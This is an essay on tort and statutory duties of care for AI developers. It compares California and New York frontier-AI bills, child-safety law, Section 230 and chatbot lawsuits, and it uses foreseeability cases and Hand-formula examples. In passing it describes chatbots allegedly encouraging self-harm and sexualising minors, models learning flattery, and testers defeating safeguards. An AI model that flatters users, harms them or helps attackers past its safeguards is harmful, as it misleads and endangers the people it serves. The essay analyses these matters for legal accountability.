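Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $150 million on computing power to train a model, using more than 10^26 operations. To test for biological misuse, the developer gives 40 biology graduates laboratory problems like those someone making a dangerous virus would have to solve. Graduates with a search engine solve 10 per cent of the problems, while those with the model solve 55 per cent, nearly as many as specialists. Outside testers then get past the model's safeguards within a day.

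The developer states in its published framework that it will not release a model with such a result until outside testers have tried for two weeks to defeat the safeguards and failed. But a rival is about to launch, so the developer releases the model anyway. It publishes its test results accurately, and nobody has been hurt.

Under the July 2024 draft of SB 1047, the developer has broken the law. Its protocol had to identify results that would provide reasonable assurance, and these results don't. The developer also hasn't followed the protocol. The release ban very likely applies too, because the model can evidently help someone with a weapon and its safeguards don't work.

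The final version of SB 1047 probably leads to the same outcome, but the reasoning takes more steps. The developer tested rigorously, which counts in its favour, but it managed the risk badly and ignored its own protocol. If its rivals would have waited, the comparison with them weakens its case further. Its best defence is that an attack remains very unlikely, so the model poses no unreasonable risk of enabling one.

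Under the Hand formula, whether the developer should have waited depends heavily on that probability. Suppose a two-week delay to repair the safeguards costs $50 million, and an attack would do $1 trillion of damage. If the repairs would remove a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack, they are worth $100 million and the developer should have waited. If they would remove a one-in-100,000 chance, they are worth only $10 million and release was reasonable. Nobody can measure such a probability with any precision. The broken promise would therefore matter a lot, because the developer had itself decided, before it was under commercial pressure, that a result like this called for a delay.

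SB 53 doesn't forbid the release. The developer has violated the law only by departing from its own framework, and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, a fiftieth of what the delay would have cost. The test result probably isn't a reportable incident, since no harm has followed. An employee who thinks the model is dangerous can report it to the state with legal protection, but the state can't stop the launch on the ground that the risk is unreasonable.

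The original RAISE Act would have required the developer to install working safeguards before the deployment, and would have prohibited the deployment if the risk was unreasonable. The developer could still have contested liability, because according to the Future of Privacy Forum that version also required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The amended Act would lead to much the same result as SB 53. Audits like those in Illinois's SB 315 would make the skipped two weeks harder to conceal, but an auditor who arrived after the launch couldn't undo it.

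If the framework had only committed the developer to "carefully consider all test results before release", both versions of SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would still apply to the decision, because each set a standard that the developer did not write. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the developer could release the same model with the same broken safeguards and comply with the law, and an auditor would find no violation.

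## What the duty attaches to, design features or model capabilities

KOSA would require platforms to take care over design features, such as autoplay, that increase minors' use. SB 1047 would have required developers to take care over what their models could help people do. A duty written for app features may be a poor fit for models, because companies decide to build features like autoplay, but a model can have abilities that nobody at the company planned.

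### Section 230 and the Speed Filter

American child-safety law concentrates on design mainly because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a stranger's video encourages a girl to starve herself, her parents generally can't sue the platform for showing it to her, but they can sue over something the platform made itself, so claimants' lawyers argue that the product is defective. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws, which gives state legislatures the same reason to regulate design.

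The leading case arose from a 2017 car crash in Wisconsin that killed two 17-year-olds and a 20-year-old. Their car ran off the road at about 113 miles an hour. Minutes earlier, one of them had opened Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which displays the user's speed on a photo or video. Snapchat also awarded trophies without telling users how to earn them. According to the parents who sued, many users suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles an hour would earn one. The parents alleged that Snap knew or should have known of this suspicion from news articles, a petition, at least three earlier accidents and another lawsuit.

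A trial judge dismissed *Lemmon v. Snap* under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it. Judge Wardlaw (2021) reasoned that a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from anything it does as a publisher. Snap could have met that duty "without altering the content that Snapchat's users generate", for example by disabling the filter in fast-moving cars.

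Wardlaw noted that the parents could not have blamed Snap for showing the boys other users' speeding videos, because that claim would treat Snap as a publisher. She also left open whether the filter caused the crash. The law professor Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit’s Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat’s Speed Filter*, reads the decision narrowly, as leaving Section 230 in place when a design defect produces harmful content from third parties. He expects most lawsuits to be such cases.

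The Speed Filter was unusually easy to separate from content because the danger came from the driving, whether or not anyone saw the picture. Autoplay is harder to separate because it needs videos to play, and other people made most of them.

### The social-media trials

Thousands of families, school districts and governments have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube over designs that allegedly encourage compulsive use. The federal judge in California who manages a large group of these cases has barred claims over some features because those features are part of the companies' role as publishers. She has let other claims proceed, including some that the companies failed to warn users.

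Meta and TikTok appealed before trial, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed their appeals in August 2026 because Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit" (Hamit, 2026, *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits*). The court therefore did not decide which features Section 230 protects, and Meta can challenge the trial judge's rulings only after a final judgment. That month, 3,137 cases were pending.

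The first jury verdict came from a California state court, where jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in the "design or operation" of their platforms on March 25, 2026, according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026). The plaintiff, known as K.G.M., had used social media compulsively as a small child and later suffered from depression and anxiety. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026)). The verdict was one of two jury decisions against technology companies in two days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026).

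Other companies can't tell from a finding about "design or operation" whether to change autoplay, notifications or age checks, or whether a safer version of any one of these would have been enough.

Meta asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused, and Meta appealed in July. California's appeals courts don't have to follow *Lemmon*, so they could draw a different line between a feature and the content it delivers.

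No later test case has reached a verdict. The next plaintiff, R.K.C., settled with three companies and dropped the claims against Meta. Two more teenagers settled with all four companies, the last being Snap on November 2 (Novak Jones, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). In August, Meta had agreed to pay nearly every state and territory up to $18 billion in total and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. The next test trials should begin in March 2027. Design claims have produced large payments and some redesign, but no appeal court has yet reviewed a verdict for the plaintiff.

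### When the product writes the words

Section 230 probably matters less for chatbots. In *Lemmon*, Wardlaw noted that internet companies remain liable for content they create or develop themselves, and a chatbot composes its own replies. But claimants against chatbot companies have another reason to focus on design, because the First Amendment protects speech and American courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products.

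Both issues arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son Sewell died by suicide after months in a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. She sued the company and Google, which she accused of helping to build the underlying model. In May 2025 the federal court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims proceed.

The defendants argued that the chatbot's output was speech its users had a right to receive. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The judge reasoned that speech has to express something, and that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model do so. The judge drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in an earlier Supreme Court case about whether any human has made an expressive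 choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

FIRE, a free-speech group, argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers train and fine-tune models through "indisputably expressive decisions" to get the outputs they want. If courts accept this argument, chatbots' words will receive more constitutional protection, but developers will also find it harder to deny choosing how their models behave.

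In ruling on product liability, the Florida judge distinguished complaints about the app's content from complaints about its design. Those about content concerned sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Those about design concerned the missing age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent material. The judge treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas expressed in it, relying partly on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver, allegedly distracted by the company's app, hit someone.

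A character's human mannerisms are harder to classify as a design feature than an age check is. Engineers add an age check to an app as code, while a character's manner of speaking depends heavily on how the company trained or instructed the model. The judge, who had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, accepted both as possible design defects without discussing the difference.

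The defendants also denied owing Sewell any duty. The judge held that by releasing the app to the public they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. That reasoning ties the duty to the decision to release, and would also apply to a company that released a model without knowing everything it could do.

CHILD USA, a child-protection group, sees in the ruling an emerging judicial understanding that the issue is how a company designed, tested and marketed its system, not what the chatbot said. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that such early wins could either give plaintiffs false hope or lead to enough lawsuits to extinguish the AI industry. Garcia agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence. The ruling shows that a design claim against a chatbot company can survive a motion to dismiss, but not that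 it can succeed at trial.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit by Adam Raine's parents, raises a similar problem with a general-purpose assistant. According to *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026), the family alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, some with over 90 per cent confidence, but never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and the family answers that he could easily bypass those redirections. In May 2026 these were still competing allegations.

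If the family's account of the flags is right, OpenAI had already built a way to detect the danger. It also had to decide whether a flag would trigger a hotline message, the end of the session, a call to a parent or nothing. That response is a design choice, as autoplay is, even if nobody at OpenAI chose the words the model wrote to Adam.

### How a capability differs from a feature

A model's capabilities, intended or not, come from training. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, explains that training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, to bring its predictions closer to the actual outcomes. Developers don't write separate code for each skill, the way Snap's engineers wrote code for the Speed Filter. This leads to four differences between capabilities and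 design features, each a matter of degree.

Developers choose design features directly, but they only partly choose a model's capabilities. They decide what data to use, how much computing power to buy and which behaviour to reward, and then find out what the model can do. Still, a company that spends months training a model to write software has chosen to make it good at coding, even if it did not intend to help hackers.

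Removing a capability is also harder than removing a design feature. Snap could delete the Speed Filter and leave the rest of the app unchanged. A model's skills share the same weights, so training one away may damage others. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, but the ability often remains, and a determined user may still reach it.

Design features are easier to detect than model capabilities. Anyone can open an app and see whether it has a Speed Filter. A test can prove that a model has a capability, but testers who find nothing may have used the wrong prompts or tools. Features pose a milder version of this problem because their effects can be hard to predict. Snap could not have learned from the filter's code that users would expect a trophy for reaching 100 miles an hour.

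Finally, a capability may serve good and bad purposes equally well. Features have mixed uses too, but a platform can often separate the good uses from the bad, for instance by turning off autoplay for teenagers at night. Negligent-design law can account for mixed uses because, as Wardlaw explains, it weighs a product's foreseeable harm against its usefulness. This test works badly for a whole general-purpose model. Such a model is useful for so many tasks, from homework to drug research, that almost any would pass, however carelessly its developer had handled one dangerous skill. It is much easier to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a particular safeguard.

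### Memory, flattery, software flaws and internet access

Four cases show how far the distinction holds up in practice:

| | Did the developer choose it? | Can the developer remove it alone? | Can tests reveal it before release? | Does it serve good and bad uses alike? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent memory in a companion bot | Yes | Yes | Yes, though its effects take time | Yes |
| Flattery learned in training | Usually not | Only partly | Mostly | It has few good uses |
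| Skill at finding software flaws | Partly, by training for code | Hardly | Not completely | Almost entirely |
| An agent's internet access | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not everything the agent may do with it | Yes |

Persistent memory is a feature in the ordinary sense, because engineers can shorten it, switch it off or limit it to adults without retraining the model. They store facts from earlier conversations and give them to the model when the user returns. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Its effect on a lonely teenager may take weeks to appear, as may the effect of a recommendation feed. A duty like KOSA's would suit memory well if it covered companion bots.

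Flattery is a tendency rather than a capability. Nearly any model can flatter, so the problem is how often it does so unasked. Training a model on users' ratings can make it flatter more, because users prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose a model endorses users' false claims 10 per cent of the time. Its developer trains a new version on thumbs-up ratings. People return to the new version more often, but it endorses false claims 25 per cent of the time. The developer didn't choose the flattery, but it did choose to train on the ratings, and it saw the test results and released the new version when it could have kept the old one. A court could compare the two versions much as it compares a car with a safer design that the manufacturer rejected. If the developer had no earlier version and ran no tests, the claimant would find it harder to show what different training would have produced.

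Skill at finding software flaws is the clearest example of a capability. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Anthropic's claim that one of its models had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A security team looking for flaws to repair needs the same help from the model as a criminal looking for flaws to exploit, until they start writing a patch or an attack. A duty to remove the skill would take it away from defenders and probably make the model worse at ordinary programming. The developer can still decide who can use the skill and how closely to supervise them.

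Internet access can make a capability dangerous. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) that is very good at finding software flaws could attack real systems over an open connection, but it can do little harm on an isolated computer. The developer or deployer decides whether an agent can browse freely or reach only approved sites, and whether it needs permission before it sends data or runs code. They can change these settings within hours.

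Negligence law can cover a danger created by a combination like this. Wardlaw described Snapchat's alleged defect as "the interplay between Snapchat's reward system and the Speed Filter". A trophy isn't dangerous by itself, and neither is a speed display used by a train passenger. By the same reasoning, a developer could breach its duty by giving internet access to an agent with a particular skill, even if the access and the skill were each acceptable separately.

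### The choices around a capability

When a model has a capability its developer didn't plan and can't remove, the developer still decides, among other things, which safeguards to add, which tools to connect, how to protect the weights, and how to release the model. The developer can change any of these decisions without training a new model.

Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, screening its conversations with a second system and suspending suspicious accounts. If a screening system stops 95 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks but also blocks 3 per cent of legitimate security work, the developer could check the identities of security firms and exempt them from screening. A regulator or court can judge whether a reasonable developer would have done this by looking at the cost, the error rates and what competitors do. A court would ask the same kinds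 of question about a night-time limit on autoplay.

Protecting the weights matters because someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's screening system and train it to stop refusing requests. The form of release matters for a similar reason. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw access, but if it publishes the weights, other people can remove the safeguards and it cannot recall the copies. A company can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group of users.

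KOSA's definition of a design feature would not cover most of these choices, because neither a screening system nor security for the weights increases minors' use of anything. Ramakrishnan lists weight storage, open-source release and internal deployment among the activities where the scope of product liability is also limited. If thieves steal an unreleased model, for example, the developer hasn't sold anyone a defective product. Negligence is broader because it applies to careless conduct of any kind. A legislature could also write a statutory duty that names these choices.

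One objection is that "design" could come to cover everything, because a lawyer can turn almost any complaint about what a model wrote into a complaint about a missing filter. Meta makes a similar argument against the K.G.M. verdict. Section 230 at least requires courts to consider where design ends and other people's content begins, but chatbot developers probably won't have that protection. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the developer could argue that the alleged defect is information, which courts don't ordinarily treat as a product. A statute requiring the filter could avoid the product question but still face a First Amendment challenge. That challenge is much weaker against requirements to secure weights or to stop an agent from breaking into a server, since these restrict what people or agents can do, not what a model may explain.

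Ramakrishnan proposes instead that claimants should not always have to identify a faulty choice. If a model did something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. This would help victims who have no access to the developer's records. It would be less useful to a developer deciding what to change before release, and it would not obviously cover a model that did exactly what a criminal asked.

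A duty of care can attach to these choices, provided that the law also considers what the model can do, because that determines how much care its developer owes. Weak security may be reasonable for a model that writes poems but not for one that can design a pathogen. The duty must also cover testing, because otherwise a developer could justify weak safeguards by never looking for dangerous capabilities. Unlike AB 1064, the vetoed chatbot bill, such a duty would not penalise a developer for finding a dangerous capability, only for responding badly to it.

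If no available safeguard works, a duty covering the developer's choices would have much the same effect as a ban on the capability. For example, if outsiders can defeat every filter within a day and the developer can't secure the weights, the only careful options may be to withhold the model or, if the danger is apparent early enough, to stop training it.

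## Who is owed the duty, child users or the public at large

Child-safety laws protect minors, but most victims of an AI-assisted attack would be strangers of any age. Whether a child-safety duty can protect them depends on why the law gives children special protection and whether those reasons apply to other people.

### Why children get special protection

Children have a limited capacity to judge, consent to or escape a risk. American law often makes allowances for this. A child can usually cancel a contract, and a landowner who owes little to adult trespassers may still have to fence off a swimming pool that attracts children. A 13-year-old who accepts an app's terms of service hasn't meaningfully consented to losing sleep from using it.

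Children are also a known class of users. A firm that knows teenagers use its app, or could easily find out, can change the app for them without changing it for adults.

The service also has a continuing relationship with the child. It deals with her every day, keeps records and can step in. Tort law already treats some relationships as a reason to require active help. If a customer collapses in a supermarket, the supermarket has to take reasonable steps to help her, while the other shoppers have no such duty. A company whose chatbot has talked to a teenager every night for months arguably has a closer tie to him than a supermarket has to its customers.

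Suppose a man dies in an attack that somebody planned with an AI model's help. He never used the model, and the developer had no relationship with him and no way of knowing who he was. He was able to understand the danger but had no chance to refuse it, whereas a teenager's parents can at least delete an app.

The California Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), which let people in another vehicle sue the maker of a defective car that had hit them. The court said that bystanders, if anything, deserve more protection than buyers, because they can't inspect the car or choose a reputable brand.

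The man killed in the attack had no relationship with the developer, so he had no claim to its active help, but he could still expect it not to endanger him carelessly.

### The general duty and its limits

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. *New Duty and Causation Analysis* reproduces section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, under which anyone whose conduct "creates a risk of physical harm" ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. Physical harm means injury, illness, death or property damage. Courts can make exceptions for a class of cases if a principle or policy justifies it.

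Section 37 presumes that someone whose conduct doesn't create such a risk has no duty. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) illustrates the difference with a pedestrian who steps in front of a car. The driver must take care to avoid hitting her, but a bystander who sees the danger doesn't have to do anything.

Stapleton (2009) objects that the Restatement never defines "creates a risk", although much depends on the phrase. A developer that releases a model able to help with cyberattacks would compare itself to the bystander, because criminals carry out the attacks. The driver seems a better comparison if the criminals could not have carried out the attacks without the model, but less so if they could have downloaded an equally capable one elsewhere.

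According to Steenson (2023), some states have rejected section 7's approach, and others still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. In those states, a judge who finds the victim's injury unforeseeable can dismiss the case before a jury considers how careful the developer was.

The general duty is narrower when the harm isn't physical. Ramakrishnan cites a New Jersey case in which a restaurant that served meat to vegetarians owed them no duty of care for their distress after eating it. Courts make exceptions for people who see a close relative killed, people who were themselves in physical danger, and a few special relationships, such as an undertaker's with a bereaved family. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender that had relied on a careless audit could not recover its purely financial loss from the accountants in negligence.

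A statute may therefore be more necessary for some harms to children than for a catastrophe. Developers already owe a general duty of care over deaths and property damage, but much of what child-safety laws try to prevent, such as distress and compulsive use, is at the edge of negligence law or outside it. The boundary of negligence law isn't firm, since the K.G.M. jury awarded damages for depression and anxiety.

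### When a criminal does the harm

A catastrophe caused by misuse involves a criminal as well as a developer. CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)* includes a New Hampshire case about a tenant who was sexually assaulted at her apartment complex. The case describes two competing rules. Everyone must take reasonable care not to expose others to unreasonable risk, but private persons have no general duty to protect others from crime. The court held that landlords don't generally have to protect tenants from criminals, but may have to if they are responsible for a known defect that foreseeably makes an attack more likely.

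A model with weak safeguards is much like a building with a broken lock. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that the modern trend is to let a third party's misuse defeat a claim only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Many frontier developers would find it hard to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, because they have publicly warned about it. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, and states could likewise differ in how they treat AI developers.

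Victims can also sue for negligent entrustment. Someone who supplies a dangerous object to a person they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it can be liable for the resulting harm. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a woman could sue a shop that had sold a rifle to her drunk former boyfriend, who then shot her. The claim depended on the shop's knowledge about that customer. Ramakrishnan notes that car dealers, by contrast, have no duty to check whether their customers hold driving licences.

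A developer that gives hacking tools to a customer it has already banned for ransomware resembles the shop in Florida. A developer that sells ordinary coding help to a stranger who shows no sign of bad intentions is closer to the car dealer. Entrustment doesn't fit well when a developer publishes a model's weights, because there is no particular customer whose warning signs it ignored. A victim would then have to rely on the general duty.

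*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) goes further. A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained the man briefly and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her about two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The psychologist's relationship with his patient was enough to create this duty, even though he had no relationship with Tarasoff.

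The continuing relationship that supports a company's duty to child users may therefore also support a duty to strangers, if the company has such a relationship with their attacker. A chatbot company may hold a fuller record of a user's intentions than any therapist does. But a therapist is trained to assess danger and sees few patients, while a chatbot has millions of users, some of whom discuss killing because they are writing fiction. Suppose a company's software flags 10,000 conversations a week about killing someone, of which ten are serious. Reporting them all would expose thousands of harmless people to the police. Having staff review the conversations and report the most alarming might be reasonable.

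Lawsuits against OpenAI by survivors and victims' families over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 are testing these questions. One woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that chatbots aren't liable when people use factual information to commit crimes (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). By November 25, it had asked the federal court to dismiss amended versions of several suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

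### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan wants negligence to be the main form of tort liability for developers of general-purpose models, partly because it protects everyone they might foreseeably injure. Product liability concentrates on consumers. For example, victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued a manufacturer whose fertiliser was allegedly used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their product claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect, although a farmer's expectations are a poor measure of the danger to bystanders.

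The same conflict could arise with AI. A developer might train a model to refuse requests that could help somebody start a pandemic, even though this would make the model somewhat less useful to legitimate biologists. If a court asked only what the model's users expected, it would give too little weight to everyone else.

Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that strict liability would lead developers to withhold useful abilities, because a developer receives only a fraction of the benefit its model produces. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner learned enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, a general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay, even if releasing the model was entirely reasonable. Weil's answer is to subsidise beneficial AI separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from disabling a specific ability that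 might get it sued, and that anyone is unlikely to design subsidies precise enough to prevent this.

Ramakrishnan also argues that if a carelessly tested chatbot draws a child into sexual conversations and causes severe distress, existing law probably gives the child no negligence claim. A general duty to avoid distressing users would go too far, because it could make a company liable for retiring a model that people had grown attached to. He proposes a narrower duty to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

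He gives several grounds for this extension. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and a developer is more closely connected to an agent it has made than an employer is to its staff. New York's highest court has also let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible, even though the loss was purely financial.

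The proposal would help with the most shocking chatbot cases but not with harms that build up slowly. A human friend who flatters a lonely 14-year-old and keeps her talking until two in the morning commits no tort, so a chatbot that did the same would usually fall outside the wider duty.

A more serious problem with relying on negligence is that judges can narrow the duty as well as widen it. Ramakrishnan counts this as an advantage because it lets judges protect useful activities. He cites *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), in which a worker allegedly caught Covid-19 through his employer's carelessness and infected his wife, who became seriously ill. The California Supreme Court accepted that such infections were foreseeable but held that the employer owed her no duty, largely because of the burden that similar claims would place on employers and the community. A court could reason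 the same way about a developer, and would be most tempted to do so when the most people had been harmed.

### A teenager, a hospital patient and the public

Suppose a companion chatbot draws a 15-year-old girl into sexual conversations for weeks. She has panic attacks and stops going to school, but has no physical injury. All three grounds for special protection apply if the company knew or should have known her age. She probably still has no ordinary negligence claim, though Ramakrishnan's wider duty would give her one. If the chatbot had only encouraged her to depend on it, even that duty probably wouldn't help, and she would need a statute such as Adam's Law, which covers severe psychological harm. If she had injured herself because of the conversations, the general duty would apply without a new law.

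The hospital patient is a 60-year-old man with a penicillin allergy. Criminals use an AI agent to break into the hospital's network and lock its records. A doctor who can't see his chart gives him penicillin, and he dies. He was not a user, so a duty owed only to users would not help his family. They could rely on the general duty if the developer released the agent carelessly and this made the attack more likely, although the developer would blame the criminals and perhaps the hospital's old software.

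The hospital might have a weaker claim than the patient's family. If it spent $30 million on the emergency and lost revenue from cancelled operations, a court might class much of that as purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan describes a milder case, in which a malfunctioning model repeatedly enters a database without damaging anything, but the owner spends heavily on investigating and improving security. Under current tort law, the owner gets no compensation.

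Finally, suppose somebody uses a model to design a virus that makes 200,000 people ill. Illness is physical harm, so section 7 covers them in principle. But a duty to warn like the one in *Tarasoff* would help them little. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn, because the threat concerned no identifiable victim. But a developer could protect the public without knowing anyone's name, by refusing the request or closing the account.

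The size of the disaster could count against the victims. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate", and section 7's policy exception allows this. The general duty would also exclude a shopkeeper who stayed healthy but lost her business during a lockdown, and people who were exposed to the virus but never fell ill.

Legislatures have written duties that extend beyond users. Section 3 of Britain's 1974 workplace safety law protects anyone a business exposes to risk, and SB 1047 defined critical harm regardless of who the victims were. Either is a better model for catastrophic risk than KOSA's duty to minors. A legislature that wanted the duty to apply in the largest cases would also have to bar courts from rejecting it on the ground that too many people were hurt.

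## Whether harm that has never happened can be foreseeable

Nobody has yet used an AI model to kill thousands of people. If victims of the first such attack sued the developer, it would probably argue that no reasonable firm could have foreseen it. Firms that make apps for children can seldom make this argument, because so many children have already come to harm.

The argument conflates three questions: whether the developer could have foreseen this kind of harm, such as deaths from an engineered virus; whether it could have foreseen the course of events, including who the attacker was and how he used the model; and how likely any of it was. Courts usually judge foreseeability by the kind of harm, and rarely expect anyone to have predicted its exact course. They consider likelihood mainly when deciding how much care was reasonable.

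### Oil on the water

The leading case on kinds of harm began with a fire in Sydney Harbour in 1951. A ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil, which drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The wharf's manager stopped work, made enquiries and concluded that the oil would not burn on water. About two days after work resumed, molten metal set fire to floating waste, which ignited the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

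In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), an appeal from Australia, the Privy Council held that a ship's operators did not have to pay for a fire involving oil spilled from the ship. Its test, quoted in *Foreseeability Standard to Establish Negligence*, was whether the damage was "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". It was foreseeable that the oil would foul the wharf, but the trial judge had found that the operators could not reasonably have known it would burn on water. The Privy Council treated fire as a different kind of damage.

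Courts don't demand more foresight than this because almost every accident is unique in its details. A driver would never be liable if he had to foresee which pedestrian he would hit and how she would fall. These details don't usually change the precaution needed either, since a driver who watches the road protects everyone on it. But if courts demanded less foresight, a careless firm would have to pay for consequences unrelated to what made its conduct careless.

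### An attack without precedent

Judge Alvin Hellerstein, of the federal court in Manhattan, applied this reasoning to a new kind of attack in *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003). People injured on the ground, and the families of people killed there, had sued the airlines and the security firms that screened passengers. The defendants accepted that they owed a duty to the passengers and crew, but argued that it did not cover people on the ground because terrorists had never before used a hijacked airliner to destroy a building.

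Hellerstein held that the crashes were within the class of hazards that airlines could foresee from careless passenger screening. A hijacked plane might well crash, and crashing planes had killed people in their homes since at least 1952. He contrasted the crashes with a New York case in which a petrol station let a customer leave his engine running and the car rolled into someone. Petrol stations make drivers switch off their engines to prevent fires and explosions, so the station was not liable for the injury.

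The owners of the World Trade Center argued that they had no duty to "anticipate and guard against crimes unprecedented in human history". Hellerstein replied that it was enough to have foreseen that the towers could have serious fires and that terrorists would want to attack them. Fireproofing and escape routes protect people whatever starts the fire, and some precautions for AI models are similarly general. For example, securing a model's weights protects the public from thieves whether they are planning a cyberattack or a pandemic.

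The ruling has limits. Hellerstein ruled before anyone had gathered evidence, so he had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true. He did not decide whether the airlines had been careless, or whether the hijackers' crimes broke the chain of causation. He also had less reason to worry about ruinous damages, because Congress had capped the defendants' liability at their insurance cover, a protection that AI developers don't have.

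Nine years later, Hellerstein reached the opposite result in a claim over a third building, Tower 7, which burning debris from the first tower had hit. The claim concerned a security checkpoint at the airport in Portland, Maine. According to JURIST's *Federal judge grants summary judgment against 9/11 negligence claim* (2012), he held that United Airlines could not have foreseen that terrorists would pass this checkpoint, fly to Boston, pass another airline's screening, hijack that airline's plane and crash it into one tower, whose collapse would bring down another building. Steptoe's *Judge Hellerstein Rules United Not Liable for World Trade Center Tower 7* quotes his concern about "potentially limitless liability".

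Courts can make the same harm look foreseeable or unforeseeable by how they describe it. "Deaths on the ground after a hijacking" sounds foreseeable, but the same deaths described as a sequence of six events do not. A claimant would describe an AI-assisted attack as "mass deaths from a biological weapon". The developer would list the steps that led to it, starting with a customer copying the model, a stranger retraining it and an amateur finding it on a forum.

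Control also matters. Hellerstein distinguished the airlines from the makers of the fertiliser that terrorists used in the Oklahoma City and 1993 World Trade Center bombings. The fertiliser makers could not choose who bought their product or what buyers did with it, whereas the airlines decided who boarded. A developer that runs its model on its own servers and can close accounts resembles the airline. One that publishes the weights looks more like the fertiliser maker, although it chose to give up the control it had.

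### How likely is likely enough?

Even a foreseeable harm may be too unlikely to require precautions. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman on the road outside a ground. Players had hit balls out of the ground about six times in 30 years, so the club could foresee that players would do so again. The House of Lords still held that the club was not negligent, because the chance of injuring anyone was so small.

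A small chance of harm can be enough for liability if the precaution is cheap. After the fire in Sydney Harbour, the owners of two damaged ships brought their own case, with different evidence. This time the judge found that a fire was possible but very unlikely. In 1966 the Privy Council held the *Wagon Mound*'s operators liable because stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

Under Learned Hand's formula, a firm must take a precaution if the burden B of doing so is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the loss L. Hand had made a similar comparison in a 1932 tugboat case, which *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) uses to show that common practice is no defence. Few tugs then carried a working radio receiver, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo a tug could lose in a storm, and everyone knew roughly how often storms came.

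Nobody knows this about AI catastrophes. In the earlier example, the developer would lose $50 million by delaying a launch for two weeks to repair its safeguards, and an attack would cause $1 trillion of damage. P is the amount by which the repair would reduce the chance of an attack.

| P | P × L | Does reasonable care require the delay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | Yes |
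| 1 in 20,000 | $50 million | The two sides are equal |
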